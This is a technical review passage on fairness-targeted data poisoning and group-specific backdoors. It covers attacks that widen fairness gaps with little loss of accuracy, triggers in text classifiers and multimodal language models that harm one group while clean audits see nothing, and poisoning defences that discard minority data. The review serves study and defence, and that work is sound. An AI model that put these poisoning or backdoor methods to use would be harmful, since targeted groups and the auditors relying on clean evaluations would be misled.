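### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 loan applications, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and poisoning changes only its decisions about group B.

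| Applications approved | Group A, both models | Group B, clean model | Group B, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 540 of 600 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Would default | 30 of 300 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| All applicants | 570 of 900 (63%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome. If Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves an application and Y is the true outcome, then

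demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B)|

equalized odds gap = the larger, over both values of y, of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B)|

The clean model has a demographic parity gap of 21 points because a larger share of group A would repay, but its equalized odds gap is zero. Poisoning raises these gaps to 37 and 40 points. The poisoned model makes only 16 more mistakes, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.4%. Equal opportunity, a weaker form of equalized odds, compares only the people who would repay.

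A gap does not show which group's treatment changed. If the poisoned model had not changed its decisions for group B but had approved 150 of group A's 300 defaulters, the equalized odds gap would also be 40 points. Accuracy would fall by 12 points, because group A is much larger.

### Early attacks on the gap

In an ordinary poisoning attack, the attacker looks for training examples that raise the model's error. To attack fairness, the attacker looks for examples that raise a measure of the fairness gap, or a weighted sum of the gap and the error. These examples typically pair one group with the favourable label and the other with the unfavourable one, so the model learns to use group membership, or anything correlated with it, to predict the outcome.

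*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) describes an early attack aimed at disparate impact, which expresses demographic parity as the ratio of the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions to the other group's. They tested it on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, used to predict who will be rearrested within two years. When the attacker had full access to the model, their graphs show that disparity grew with the amount of poison while accuracy changed less. When the attacker had to develop the poison on a substitute model, the results became erratic once the poison exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes dropped enough to expose the attack. Poison designed to reduce accuracy widened the gap much less.

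On artificial data, the attack made the model wrongly reject fewer members of the disadvantaged group, but the gap still widened because the model also wrongly favoured more members of the privileged group. On COMPAS, the attack made the model wrongly reject more members of the disadvantaged group.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, targeted demographic parity and equal opportunity between men and women. They tested their attacks on COMPAS, on a survey of drug use, and on German Credit, which labels loan applicants as good or bad risks. Their influence attack searches for poisoned data points that tie the model's scores to sex, and it widened the gaps most. Their anchoring attack reduces accuracy less. It adds near-copies of real people's records with the opposite label, which is favourable for the advantaged group and unfavourable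 for the other.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, reran the anchoring attack with as many poisoned examples as clean ones. They generated 100 candidate sets of poisoned examples and kept the one that left accuracy highest. For logistic regression on COMPAS, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, while the demographic parity gap grew by 15.5 points and the equalized odds gap by 33.6. When they instead kept the set that produced the widest gaps, the gaps grew by 60.8 and 66.5 points, but accuracy fell by 13.4. An attack can therefore widen fairness gaps substantially while barely changing accuracy, although here half of the training data was poisoned.

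### Why training for fairness can increase the damage

Training a model under a fairness constraint limits the gap between groups on the training data. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the attacker wanted to lower the accuracy of models trained for equalized odds, but the poison also widened their gaps. In the main version, the attacker chose which genuine records to add but could not alter any record or label. The table gives the equalized odds gap between two racial groups on clean COMPAS test data, in percentage points, with poison equal to 10% of the clean training set.

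| Limit on the training gap | No poison | Poison designed for ordinary models | Poison designed for fair models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 26 | not reported |
| 10 points | 11 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 point | 6 | 30 | 37 |
| Zero | 7 | 27 | 53 |

These figures are averages over 100 runs, so chance cannot explain the large increases. When the poison was designed for ordinary models, the two models with the strictest fairness constraints ended up about as unfair as the unconstrained model. They became clearly more unfair only when the attacker took the constraint into account.

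The fair models also lost more accuracy. Without poison, an unconstrained model was right about 94% of the time. When the poison reached 20% of the size of the clean data, the fair models were hardly better than always giving the more common answer, which would be right about 61% of the time.

Most of the strongest poison belonged to the smallest subgroup, people in the smaller racial group who had that group's less common outcome. This subgroup made up 7.2% of the clean training data, or about 152 of 2,111 records. If an attacker adds 211 records to it, the poisoned records outnumber the genuine ones.

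An unconstrained model can ignore those 211 records because they are only 9% of the training data. Chang and colleagues found that such models classified almost none of the poison correctly. A model trained for equalized odds can't ignore the poison, because the constraint compares error rates and gives a small subgroup's rate the same weight as a large one's. If the model classifies 90% of the 152 genuine records correctly and all of the poison incorrectly, the subgroup's measured error rate is 62%. The model could satisfy the constraint by misclassifying 62% of the larger racial group's records with the same outcome, about 420 of 671.

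The test data contain no poison, so the error rates on them would be 10% in the smaller group and 62% in the larger one, a gap of 52 points. This is close to the measured 53 points partly by luck, because the 90% is invented and real models can also learn some of the poison. But the example shows how a model that looks fair on its training data can be very unfair on other data. The larger group also suffers more in the example, as Chang and colleagues found in the fair models. In the unconstrained model, the smaller group lost more.

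The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect. Chang and colleagues removed from the clean training and test data the 40% of records that a preliminary model fitted worst, then let the attacker choose from them. On the full dataset, logistic regression was only 66.6% accurate. A model already trained on many of these difficult cases might change less when a few hundred more were added.

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, extended this work to demographic parity and let the attacker choose how much weight to give accuracy and the gap. They used COMPAS, with the same filtering, and Adult. On Adult, more poison generally lowered accuracy and widened the gap. The table shows the COMPAS results, again with 10% poison, for an attack that put all its weight on the gap and could alter the records it added.

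| Constraint in training | Accuracy | Gap of that kind on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, within 12 points | 95.0% → 90.8% | 10.8 → 19.5 |
| Equalized odds, within 5 points | 94.8% → 89.7% | 8.2 → 20.7 |
| Demographic parity, within 12 points | 88.7% → 88.3% | 17.5 → 24.6 |
| Demographic parity, within 5 points | 76.8% → 79.1% | 9.5 → 15.9 |

In the last row, the poisoned model is more accurate than the clean one, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see an improvement. Enforcing demographic parity lowers accuracy when outcomes differ between groups, and tightening the limit from 12 points to 5 had lowered the clean model's accuracy by 12 points. Poison that stops the constraint from working on new data can restore some of that accuracy.

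Van and colleagues conclude that stricter fairness constraints make a model less vulnerable under demographic parity, because the stricter model has a smaller gap under attack. But its gap was also smaller before the attack, and the attack widened both models' gaps by about the same amount (7.1 and 6.4 points). Under equalized odds, the stricter model's gap grew more. Each figure is an average of only five runs on 528 test records, so small differences between figures mean little.

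### Making the model predict the group

Chan and Tong's own method, the Proportional Fairness Attack, is designed to make the gaps as wide as possible. Both gaps reach 100 points if a model gives everyone in one group the favourable answer and everyone in the other group the unfavourable one, so the attacker adds records labelled that way.

The attacker has the training data and repeatedly trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model. At each step, the attacker picks a group, finds real members to whom the surrogate does not yet give the label assigned to that group, and adds copies of them with that label. After producing 100 candidate sets of poison, the attacker keeps the one with the best combined score for fairness gap and accuracy.

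The paper proves that this kind of poison works against naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. As the number of matching records grows, group membership becomes overwhelming evidence for the label. If the attacker also makes the other features uninformative, group membership alone determines the prediction. However, the proof assumes an unlimited amount of poison and does not show that accuracy will stay high.

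Chan and Tong tested the attack on four common classifiers and the three datasets that Mehrabi and colleagues had used, grouping people by sex. The table lists the changes they reported in accuracy, demographic parity gap and equalized odds gap, in that order and in points, when poison made up half of the final training data.

| Classifier | German Credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0, +27.3, +45.3 | −40.5, +77.6, +82.5 | −41.9, +77.6, +77.5 |
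| Logistic regression | −23.5, +78.2, +82.8 | −24.4, +78.7, +83.4 | −28.1, +76.8, +77.0 |
| Decision tree | −21.5, +63.7, +76.5 | −20.5, +57.5, +72.9 | −30.6, +77.5, +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −18.5, +15.2, +32.4 | −24.9, +67.2, +74.9 | −4.4, +11.4, +15.9 |

The new attack produced much wider gaps than the anchoring attacks. The difference is clearest for decision trees and nearest neighbours, where anchoring never widened the equalized odds gap by more than about 21 points and sometimes narrowed it. The new attack widened both gaps in all twelve settings, and Chan and Tong report that it also had a stronger effect than anchoring at most of the smaller doses.

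The paper describes the attack as "maintaining overall performance", but at this dose accuracy fell by at least 18 points in eleven of the twelve settings, which any developer would notice. The attack's goal makes a large loss unavoidable. Based on the group sizes and outcomes in the paper, a model that predicted purely by sex would be right about 62% of the time on German Credit, 59% on drug use and 51% on COMPAS. On German Credit and COMPAS, that is worse than always predicting the most common outcome. The anchoring attack that lowered accuracy by 0.3 points is a better example of damage that accuracy hides.

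Some of the accuracy losses are hard to believe as stated. If naive Bayes started near the 66.6% that Chang and colleagues found for logistic regression on their version of COMPAS, a loss of 41.9 points would leave it at about 25%. Reversing its predictions would then give 75% accuracy, better than the clean model. The clean model may have started higher. Or the table may give losses as a proportion of the original accuracy, as the paper's formula for choosing poison does, in which case accuracy would fall to about 39%, still too low to be useful.

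The German Credit results are also imprecise. All accuracy changes are multiples of half a point, as they would be in a single run on a test set of 200 people. If the test set has the same proportions as the training data, about 64 of them would belong to the smaller group, and 23 of those would have the outcome the paper counts as favourable. One changed prediction among those 23 moves their approval rate by more than 4 points. This matters for the small effects of the older attacks, though not for a gap that grows by 80 points.

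Chan and Tong leave attackers whose surrogate differs from the victim's model to future work. They do the same for models trained for fairness, so it is unclear how their attack would affect the models that Chang and colleagues found most exposed.

### A gap that more data cannot close

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) prove in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that neither a better learning method nor a larger dataset can solve the problem in general. Either might still defeat all of the attacks described here.

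In their model, the adversary gains control of each training example with probability α. The adversary cannot choose which ones but can replace them with anything. The adversary also knows the learning method, the clean data and the true distribution they were drawn from, while the learner sees only the corrupted dataset.

They construct a small set of possible classifiers for which every learning method can fail. For any method, there is some data distribution and some adversary such that, with probability at least one half, the method picks a classifier that is as accurate as any in the set but has an unnecessarily large demographic parity gap. Compared with another classifier in the set that is equally accurate, its gap is larger by at least

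min(α / (2P₀), 1),

where P₀ is the rarer group's share of the population. If the adversary controls 1% of the data, the excess is at least 2.5 points when the rarer group makes up 20% of the population, 10 points when it makes up 5%, and 50 points when it makes up 1%.

Group size matters because a small share of the whole dataset can be large relative to a small group's data. In a dataset of 10,000 records, an adversary with 1% controls 100 of them. A group that makes up 5% has 500 records, so the adversary can contradict a fifth of the group's data. As in the theorem about subpopulation attacks, the learner cannot distinguish the genuine records from an equally large set of false ones. If it fits the false ones, the group can lose 20 points of accuracy, which lowers overall accuracy by only 1 point. More data would not help if the proportions stayed the same. With a million records, 10,000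 false records would contradict 10,000 genuine ones, and the learner still could not distinguish them.

The formula guarantees 10 points here, not 20. A related proof by Konstantinov and Lampert suggests why. The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, the rarer group's qualified members have feature X and the common group's unqualified members have feature Y. In the other, these features are swapped. Whichever world is real, the adversary adds records from the other one until both worlds would produce the same data. Only half of that poison can imitate the rarer group, because the other half has to imitate the common one. In this version, choosing the wrong classifier also lowers accuracy by about 1 point. In the version with no accuracy loss, the competing classifiers differ only in how they treat the groups.

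For equal opportunity, P₀ becomes the share of people who are both in the rarer group and qualified. If the group makes up 5% of people and half of them are qualified, that share is 2.5%, and an adversary who controls 1% of the data can force an excess gap of about 19 points.

Konstantinov and Lampert also construct learning methods whose worst-case gap grows at the same rate, α / P₀, so the lower bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. But the constants are large. When some classifier is best for both accuracy and fairness, their guarantee for demographic parity limits the excess gap to 8α / (P₀/3 + α), plus a term that vanishes with more data. This limit is below 100 points only if the rarer group's share, P₀, is more than 21 times the poisoned share, α, so with 1% poison and a 5% group the guarantee doesn't exclude a gap of any size.

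The impossibility result describes a worst case and does not predict what would happen on COMPAS or any other real dataset. It depends on a suitable distribution and a restricted set of classifiers. If the learner could choose a classifier that approves everyone, for example, it could always avoid a gap, though usually with much lower accuracy. The result covers demographic parity and equal opportunity between two groups, but not equalized odds. It also does not apply to weaker adversaries. Earlier work that Konstantinov and Lampert cite shows that a learner can sometimes recover a fair model when only the labels or only the group memberships are wrong.

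Finally, the theorem assumes that the learner has no trusted data. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest that even a small verified dataset could help, both in training and in checking the finished model. But as with subpopulation attacks, the dataset has to cover the affected group. A random sample of 200 verified records would include only about ten from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

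## Backdoors whose trigger harms one group

A backdoor can leave a model equally accurate for all groups on ordinary inputs but make it fail for one group when the attacker's trigger is present. Comparing accuracy across groups on a clean, trusted test set won't reveal this failure, even if the set covers every group, because clean inputs don't contain the trigger.

### Tying the harm to a trigger and a group

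In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) planted such backdoors in text classifiers. In their main example, a website uses a classifier to remove toxic comments. The attacker wants toxic comments on Jewish topics to get through if they contain certain words. The filter should work as before on comments that lack those words or are about other topics. The attacker can change part of the training data but has no access to the model.

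Adding the trigger and a false label only to comments about the targeted group did not confine the backdoor to that group. The model passed 97.6% of triggered comments about the group, but also 97.4% of other triggered comments. Xue and colleagues limited this effect, which is similar to the spillover between classes described earlier, in the same way as *Demon in the Variant*. They added triggered comments about other groups with correct labels, so that the model had to learn the combination of trigger and topic. The model then passed 79.5% of triggered comments about the targeted group and 24.4% of the others. With more effective trigger words, the rates were 91.1% and 21.8%.

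Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, had encountered the same problem with hospital records. Their models predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, and the trigger was a pattern of missing measurements. They targeted patients who weighed more than 80 kg, but the attack also spoiled predictions for lighter patients. They concentrated the harm on heavier patients by adding triggered records of lighter patients with correct labels. On triggered records of heavier patients, all four models then did worse than random guessing when the attack made them falsely predict death, and two did when it made them falsely predict survival.

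Joe and colleagues measured clean performance only for all patients together, so heavier patients may also have lost accuracy on clean records. The risk is greatest when the attack hides deaths, which were 13.5% of the training data. Poisoning 5% of all records then uses more than a third of the deaths, and overall clean performance did fall at that rate in their untargeted attack. If the same number of poisoned records came only from heavier patients, that group would lose an even larger share of its clean examples.

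### Small gaps on clean inputs, large gaps with the trigger

Xue and colleagues measure unfairness as

gap = |accuracy on the targeted group − accuracy on everyone else|

and calculate it once on clean inputs and once with the trigger added to every input. The table gives results for RoBERTa, an older language model, and Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the gaps are in percentage points.

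| Task and targeted group | Model | Clean accuracy | Clean gap | Triggered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, Jewish topics | RoBERTa | 89.3% → 88.4% | 2.7 → 3.2 | 45.5 |
| Toxic comments, Jewish topics | Llama-3 | 91.5% → 91.2% | 2.0 → 2.1 | 42.8 |
| Sentiment, women | RoBERTa | 86.9% → 85.7% | 3.2 → 4.0 | 49.1 |
| Sentiment, women | Llama-3 | 90.7% → 89.3% | 2.1 → 2.4 | 55.9 |
| News topics, Asia | RoBERTa | 89.8% → 87.2% | 0.5 → 1.2 | 78.6 |
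| News topics, Asia | Llama-3 | 90.7% → 90.1% | 0.3 → 0.9 | 76.5 |

The clean gap rose by between 0.1 and 1.0 points in all nine combinations of task and model, three of which used another model, XLNet. In the toxic-comment test, the clean gap also grew steadily with the dose, from 2.67 points without poison to 3.32 at the highest dose, so the attack probably has a small side effect on clean inputs.

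The demographic parity gap in the same test grew more, from 14.3 to 18.5 points, while the equal opportunity gap rose only from 7.4 to 8.2. Xue and colleagues describe these values as similar to the clean model's. A developer might question the increase of about 4 points in the demographic parity gap, but only with an unpoisoned model for comparison.

The 45.5-point accuracy gap with the trigger present probably understates the harm, because accuracy also counts harmless comments, which the attacker wants the filter to pass. If the success rates above cover only toxic comments, as seems likely from the figures, the filter misses 91.1% of toxic comments on Jewish topics and 21.8% of other toxic comments, a difference of 69 points.

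The wide gaps on news may partly reflect how easy the group is to recognise. Xue and colleagues counted an article as about Asia if it contained any keyword from a list of countries, leaders and events, which also includes "Red Square" and "G20 Summit". A model can therefore detect membership from a single phrase. As with the chest X-rays, an attacker should find it harder to single out a group that the model can't recognise.

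### Do ordinary backdoors treat groups alike?

According to Xue and colleagues, conventional backdoors behave uniformly across groups and so have little effect on fairness. As evidence, they tested RIPPLES, a backdoor that ignores group membership, on the toxic-comment data. With the trigger, the model passed 98.1% of comments about the targeted group and 97.9% of the others, and the accuracy gap was 0.42 points. *TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the attack for images, reports a similar result for photographs of faces, where an ordinary trigger worked on 99.9% of women and 99.7% of men.

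Triggers this strong leave almost no room for groups to differ. A fainter trigger might work unevenly, as Wei and colleagues found for classes.

Results on clean inputs show whether an ordinary backdoor harms a group as a side effect, but this evidence is thinner. In the face test, the clean gap rose from 0.96 to 1.21 points. For the toxic comments, Xue and colleagues found in their comparison of attacks that the clean gap rose from 2.67 to 3.87 points with RIPPLES. But in their test of BadFair's components, a group-blind backdoor with the same figures as RIPPLES on triggered inputs had a clean gap of 1.96 points. The two results may come from separate runs of the same attack, in which case the direction of the effect is unknown, or from the same runs, in which case at least one figure is wrong.

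The gap is reported without a sign, so a change from 2.67 to 1.96 could mean that it narrowed by 0.7 points or that it reversed direction, a change of 4.6 points. Separate accuracies for the two groups would show which happened.

In a larger comparison, *FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three conventional backdoors on two datasets of abusive language with three kinds of classifier. None of the 18 combinations widened the demographic parity or equal opportunity gap by more than 0.14 points, although accuracy fell by 4.8 to 8.6 points.

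This support for the claim is weaker than it looks, because Liang and colleagues do not say whether the test texts contained the trigger. On one dataset, the unpoisoned classifiers were right 73% to 76% of the time, and always answering "not abusive" would have been right about 73% of the time. A classifier that barely separates abusive from harmless text can hardly treat groups differently. Some of the stability in the gaps is also hard to believe. In one case, about 185 more of roughly 3,300 test answers were wrong, yet neither gap changed by more than a hundredth of a point.

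Together, the experiments make a large side effect on these groups unlikely, at least when the poison is spread over everyone. Each experiment compares only two broad groups, so they provide little evidence about small subgroups. *FIDA* (2026), which attacks face-recognition features, found that neither ordinary performance nor attack success was completely uniform across five race groups.

### A gap that survived further training

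Developers often download a model and train it further on their own data, which can erase a backdoor. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) describes a backdoor designed to survive this further training in multimodal language models, which take both images and text. The attacker has more power than in BadFair, because they train the model themselves and publish it for others to download.

They measured disparity as Xue and colleagues did, on clean and triggered inputs. They tested LLaVA (7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) and DeepSeek-VL (1.3 billion) on chest X-rays, celebrity portraits and photographs of skin lesions. In the skin test, the trigger is meant to make the model diagnose women's lesions as melanoma and leave men's diagnoses unchanged. It combines a faint pattern over the image with extra text in the question. After release, the model goes through two more rounds of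 training, each on lesions from different parts of the body.

The table shows accuracy on skin lesions after training with LoRA, a common method. The DeepSeek-VL rows are calculated from the published overall accuracies and gaps, which are consistent with only one count of correct answers for each sex.

| Model | Women, clean | Men, clean | Women, triggered | Men, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
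| LLaVA, at release | 83.9% | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA, after two rounds | 96.1% | 95.5% | 62.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL, at release | 77.4% | 63.6% | 24.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL, after two rounds | 87.0% | 77.4% | 3.9% | 73.7% |

For LLaVA, the triggered gap fell from 49.2 to 30.9 points. The trigger lowered women's accuracy by 73 points at release and by 34 points after two rounds. But the clean gap had shrunk to 0.6 points, so the final model would have looked fair in a clean audit.

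Luo and Shu adapted TrojFair and BadFair for comparison, and the gaps these attacks produced fell from 64.3 and 55.7 points to 8.8 and 6.4. The LLaVA percentages match a final test set of 77 women and 133 men. With a test set that size, the 8.8-point gap has a standard error of 4.7 points, so TrojFair's backdoor may have disappeared. The 30.9-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points and is too large to be chance.

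For DeepSeek-VL, the gap grew from 12 to 70 points. At release, the trigger disrupted diagnoses for both sexes. Two rounds later men had largely recovered, and the model was right about only 3 of the 77 women. On clean images, the same model was 9.6 points more accurate for women than for men. An auditor who noticed that difference would have worried about the wrong group. (With so few patients, the difference may itself be chance.)

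The gap also persisted in other tests but was often smaller. On chest X-rays, it fell from 22.7 to 14.4 points with LoRA. On portraits, the final gaps ranged from 10 to 27 points across the three models. When Luo and Shu trained the backdoor on one collection of skin lesions and tested it on another from a different patient population, the gaps were only 5 to 12 points.

Luo and Shu write that they poisoned 10% of the training data at each stage, which casts some doubt on whether the backdoor "survived" later training. If those stages include the two later rounds, the model was learning the backdoor again, which would help to explain the growth in DeepSeek-VL. But they describe an attacker with no access to the victim's data, which rules this out, and the two older attacks would probably not have faded if the later rounds had included fresh poison. The 10% figure may refer only to the attacker's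 own simulation of later training.

They also report that replay, which mixes old examples into new training, strengthened the backdoor, raising the gap to 71 points. This result is uncertain because they compare it with gaps of 58 to 69 points for the other methods, while their main results for the same model and data show gaps of 28 to 33 points.

The main results include no unpoisoned model, so they can't show whether the backdoor caused any of the clean gaps.

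### What an audit of clean data can find

An audit of clean data by group can find harm that occurs on clean inputs, whatever its cause. When Xue and colleagues flipped labels for comments on Jewish topics without using a trigger, the gap on clean inputs reached 75.8 points. An audit can also find unfairness that poisoning did not cause. In a test on skin diseases by Zheng and colleagues, the unpoisoned model already had a gap of 13.1 points between patients under 20 and everyone else. The backdoored model had a similar gap of 13.7 points on clean images, which an audit would have found, but the audit would have missed the gap of 65.7 points on triggered images.

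More clean data would not help, and neither would dividing the groups more finely, because two models that give the same answer to every clean input get the same score on any clean test.

The exception is a trigger that occurs naturally. *FIDA* notes that glasses, facial hair and lip colour can serve as triggers, so some people may match a trigger by accident. A clean test set then contains a few triggered inputs, but probably too few to change a group's average much. An auditor would therefore have to test people with glasses separately within each group.

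In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) used a trigger that describes a group. They taught classifiers of film reviews to treat praise for a strong male actor as negative. When they poisoned at least 5% of the training data, the attack also worked every time on BERT and RoBERTa with words that had not appeared in the poisoned data. An audit with ordinary sentences praising male and female actors could find this kind of backdoor, because the harmful behaviour extends beyond the exact trigger.

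An auditor has to search for an arbitrary trigger. In BadFair, a trigger of one token (a word or part of a word) produced a gap of 21 points, and a trigger of three tokens produced a gap of 45.5. An auditor could try each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary, but there are more than 100 trillion sequences of three. Detectors instead work backwards from the model to find text that pushes inputs into one class. Two such detectors each caught at least 49 of 50 models with the RIPPLES backdoor but only 6 and 9 of 50 with BadFair, probably because they searched for a trigger that works on everyone.

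Searching separately within each group helped a little. Xue and colleagues correctly sorted 14 of 20 models into clean and backdoored this way. Random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time. In *TrojFair*, a search based on the same idea correctly sorted 10 to 12 of 20 image models. Both searches assume that the defender knows which attribute defines the groups.

An auditor may not need the exact trigger to detect a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor in a language model that activates when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. The model's internal responses stood out clearly both for prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession and for obsessive prompts about other fiction. Triggers made of random words may have no related inputs like these. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) suggests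 applying systematic changes to inputs before deployment and checking whether the answers shift consistently for some groups, which would work only if one of the changes resembles the trigger. In systems that look up documents before answering, the auditor also has to search the documents, because an attacker can reinforce a backdoor by planting text in them, as *Your RAG is Unfair* (2025) describes.

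An investigator who has the trigger must still compare results with and without it for each group separately, because the overall attack success rate, like overall accuracy, can hide harm to a small group.

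## Poisoning defences that remove minority data

A developer who cannot find a trigger may try to clean the data before training a model on them. Many defences do this by discarding the examples that look most unusual. Genuine examples from small groups look unusual too, so a defence can remove much of a group's data along with the poison. The model then gets worse at recognising that group, while overall accuracy barely changes.

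### Why rare examples look like poison

A poisoned example usually contradicts similar examples, so a model learns it slowly. Many defences therefore look for training examples that have a high loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) or that push the model's parameters in an unusual direction.

On Waterbirds, minority images show the same signs as poisoned ones. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images, so a model soon learns to treat a land background as evidence of a landbird. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability of "landbird" both to one of these images and to a real landbird that an attacker has relabelled "waterbird". Both images are labelled "waterbird", so they have the same loss and the same errors at the model's two outputs. A defence can tell them apart only by other features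 of the images.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) shows how strongly such a sign can single out minorities. The method flags training images whose classification is fragile, to give them more weight. On Waterbirds, it flagged 169 of the 240 images in the two minority groups (70%) and about 6% of the rest. A defence that discarded the flagged images would lose most of both minorities.

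### Worst-group accuracy under EPIc

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly discards the most isolated examples during training. EPIc measures isolation using each example's gradient, the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on Waterbirds and on a random tenth of CelebA, three times in each setting.

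The experiments used a dirty-label backdoor with a white square as the trigger, a subpopulation attack, and a clean-label attack meant to make the model misclassify five chosen test images. Poison made up 2% of the training set in the subpopulation attack and 1% in the other two. In the backdoor and subpopulation attacks, the poison had the same combination of label and attribute as the smallest group. On CelebA, for example, the attacker labelled dark-haired men "blond", which makes it hard for a defence to remove the poison without also removing genuine blond men.

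To isolate the effect of losing minority images, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared standard EPIc with two altered versions. One never discards images from under-represented groups, and the other discards them as early as possible. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation across runs.

| Data and attack | Minority images kept | Standard EPIc | Minority images dropped early | Overall accuracy, kept → standard |
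|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% ± 3.2 | 40.5% ± 4.5 | 34.8% ± 1.1 | 93.9% → 94.0% |
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% ± 2.5 | 55.8% ± 6.0 | 50.7% ± 6.9 | 95.5% → 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1% ± 3.0 | 55.3% ± 3.2 | 48.1% ± 7.3 | 94.6% → 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, clean-label | 50.2% ± 2.0 | 43.5% ± 7.8 | 44.3% ± 8.3 | 95.8% → 94.6% |

EPIc discarded the smallest group at about the same rate as the poison, and eventually removed most of both. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 14.3 points lower than when the defence kept the minority images. If the worst group is again blond men, that drop lowers overall accuracy by only 0.13 points, and small gains in other groups offset it.

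The CelebA difference is about 4.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with three runs. The three Waterbirds differences are between 3 and 7 points. None is significant alone, though all go in the same direction.

### Compared with no defence

The table shows that discarding minority images does harm, but it has no undefended model, so it does not show that EPIc leaves minorities worse off than no defence would. The nearest figures in the paper are for ordinary training on all of CelebA under the subpopulation attack, which gave worst-group accuracy between 41.1% and 47.2%. The standard model that Sagawa and colleagues trained without poison reached 41.1%. EPIc's 40.5% is therefore close to what a developer could expect without the defence.

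The version that kept minority images may have done better than an undefended model, because discarding other images raised the minority's share of the data. On Waterbirds, the standard model of Sagawa and colleagues reached 60.0%, about 4 points more than EPIc under the backdoor attack, though with a different network.

The gap on CelebA also shrank as the training set grew:

| Share of CelebA used | Minority images kept | Standard EPIc | Minority images dropped early |
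|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 34.8% |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 37.7% |

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call the gap persistent, but on the full dataset it is only 2.3 points, well within the spread between runs. The full CelebA dataset has nearly 1,500 blond men, compared with about 150 in a tenth of it. EPIc may be less likely to treat each of these images as isolated when there are more similar ones around it. If so, the danger is greatest for groups with few examples in absolute terms.

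From each training run, the researchers kept the version of the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. This probably made all these figures better than a developer without group labels would get, because that developer would have to choose a version by overall accuracy.

### Federated defences

For federated learning, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did compare defences with an undefended model. In each round, the server chose 10 of 100 participants and combined their updates in a way that limits the influence of outliers, instead of simply averaging them. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values before averaging. SparseFed changes only the 400,000 parameters with the largest updates, less than 5% of the total. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

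| Defence | Loss of worst-group accuracy | Loss of overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed with momentum | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed with momentum, minorities held by 10% of participants | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

The median is the clearest case of a defence causing hidden damage. With it, overall accuracy rose slightly while the worst-served group lost 24 points. Suppose three of ten participants hold images of a rare group that would raise a parameter by 1, and the other seven would leave it unchanged. The average raises the parameter by 0.3, but the median leaves it unchanged. The defence is meant to remove the influence of three attackers in the same way. The section on label flipping describes the same problem for honest participants with unusual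 class mixes.

In this example the trimmed mean would still raise the parameter by 0.17, yet in the experiment it did more damage than the median. It also lowered overall accuracy by 10.6 points, so it probably disrupted training in general. The SparseFed results vary too much between runs to estimate how large the harm was.

### Boosting hard examples also boosts poison

Methods that try to help minorities without group labels have the opposite problem, because they can give poisoned examples more weight. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second on data with many copies of the examples that the first misclassified. GEORGE clusters examples by a first model's internal responses and gives more weight to clusters with a high loss.

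Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran Just Train Twice on all of CelebA with the backdoor attack. It selected 96.7% of the images of blond men for repetition, but also 99.9% of the poisoned images and 9.8% of the other images. The attack success rate was 97.7%, measured here as the share of test images that the model classified correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. The rate was 0.3% when the researchers manually removed the poisoned images from the repeated set. Worst-group accuracy was about 79% in both cases and overall accuracy differed by one point, so nobody would have detected the backdoor from either measure.

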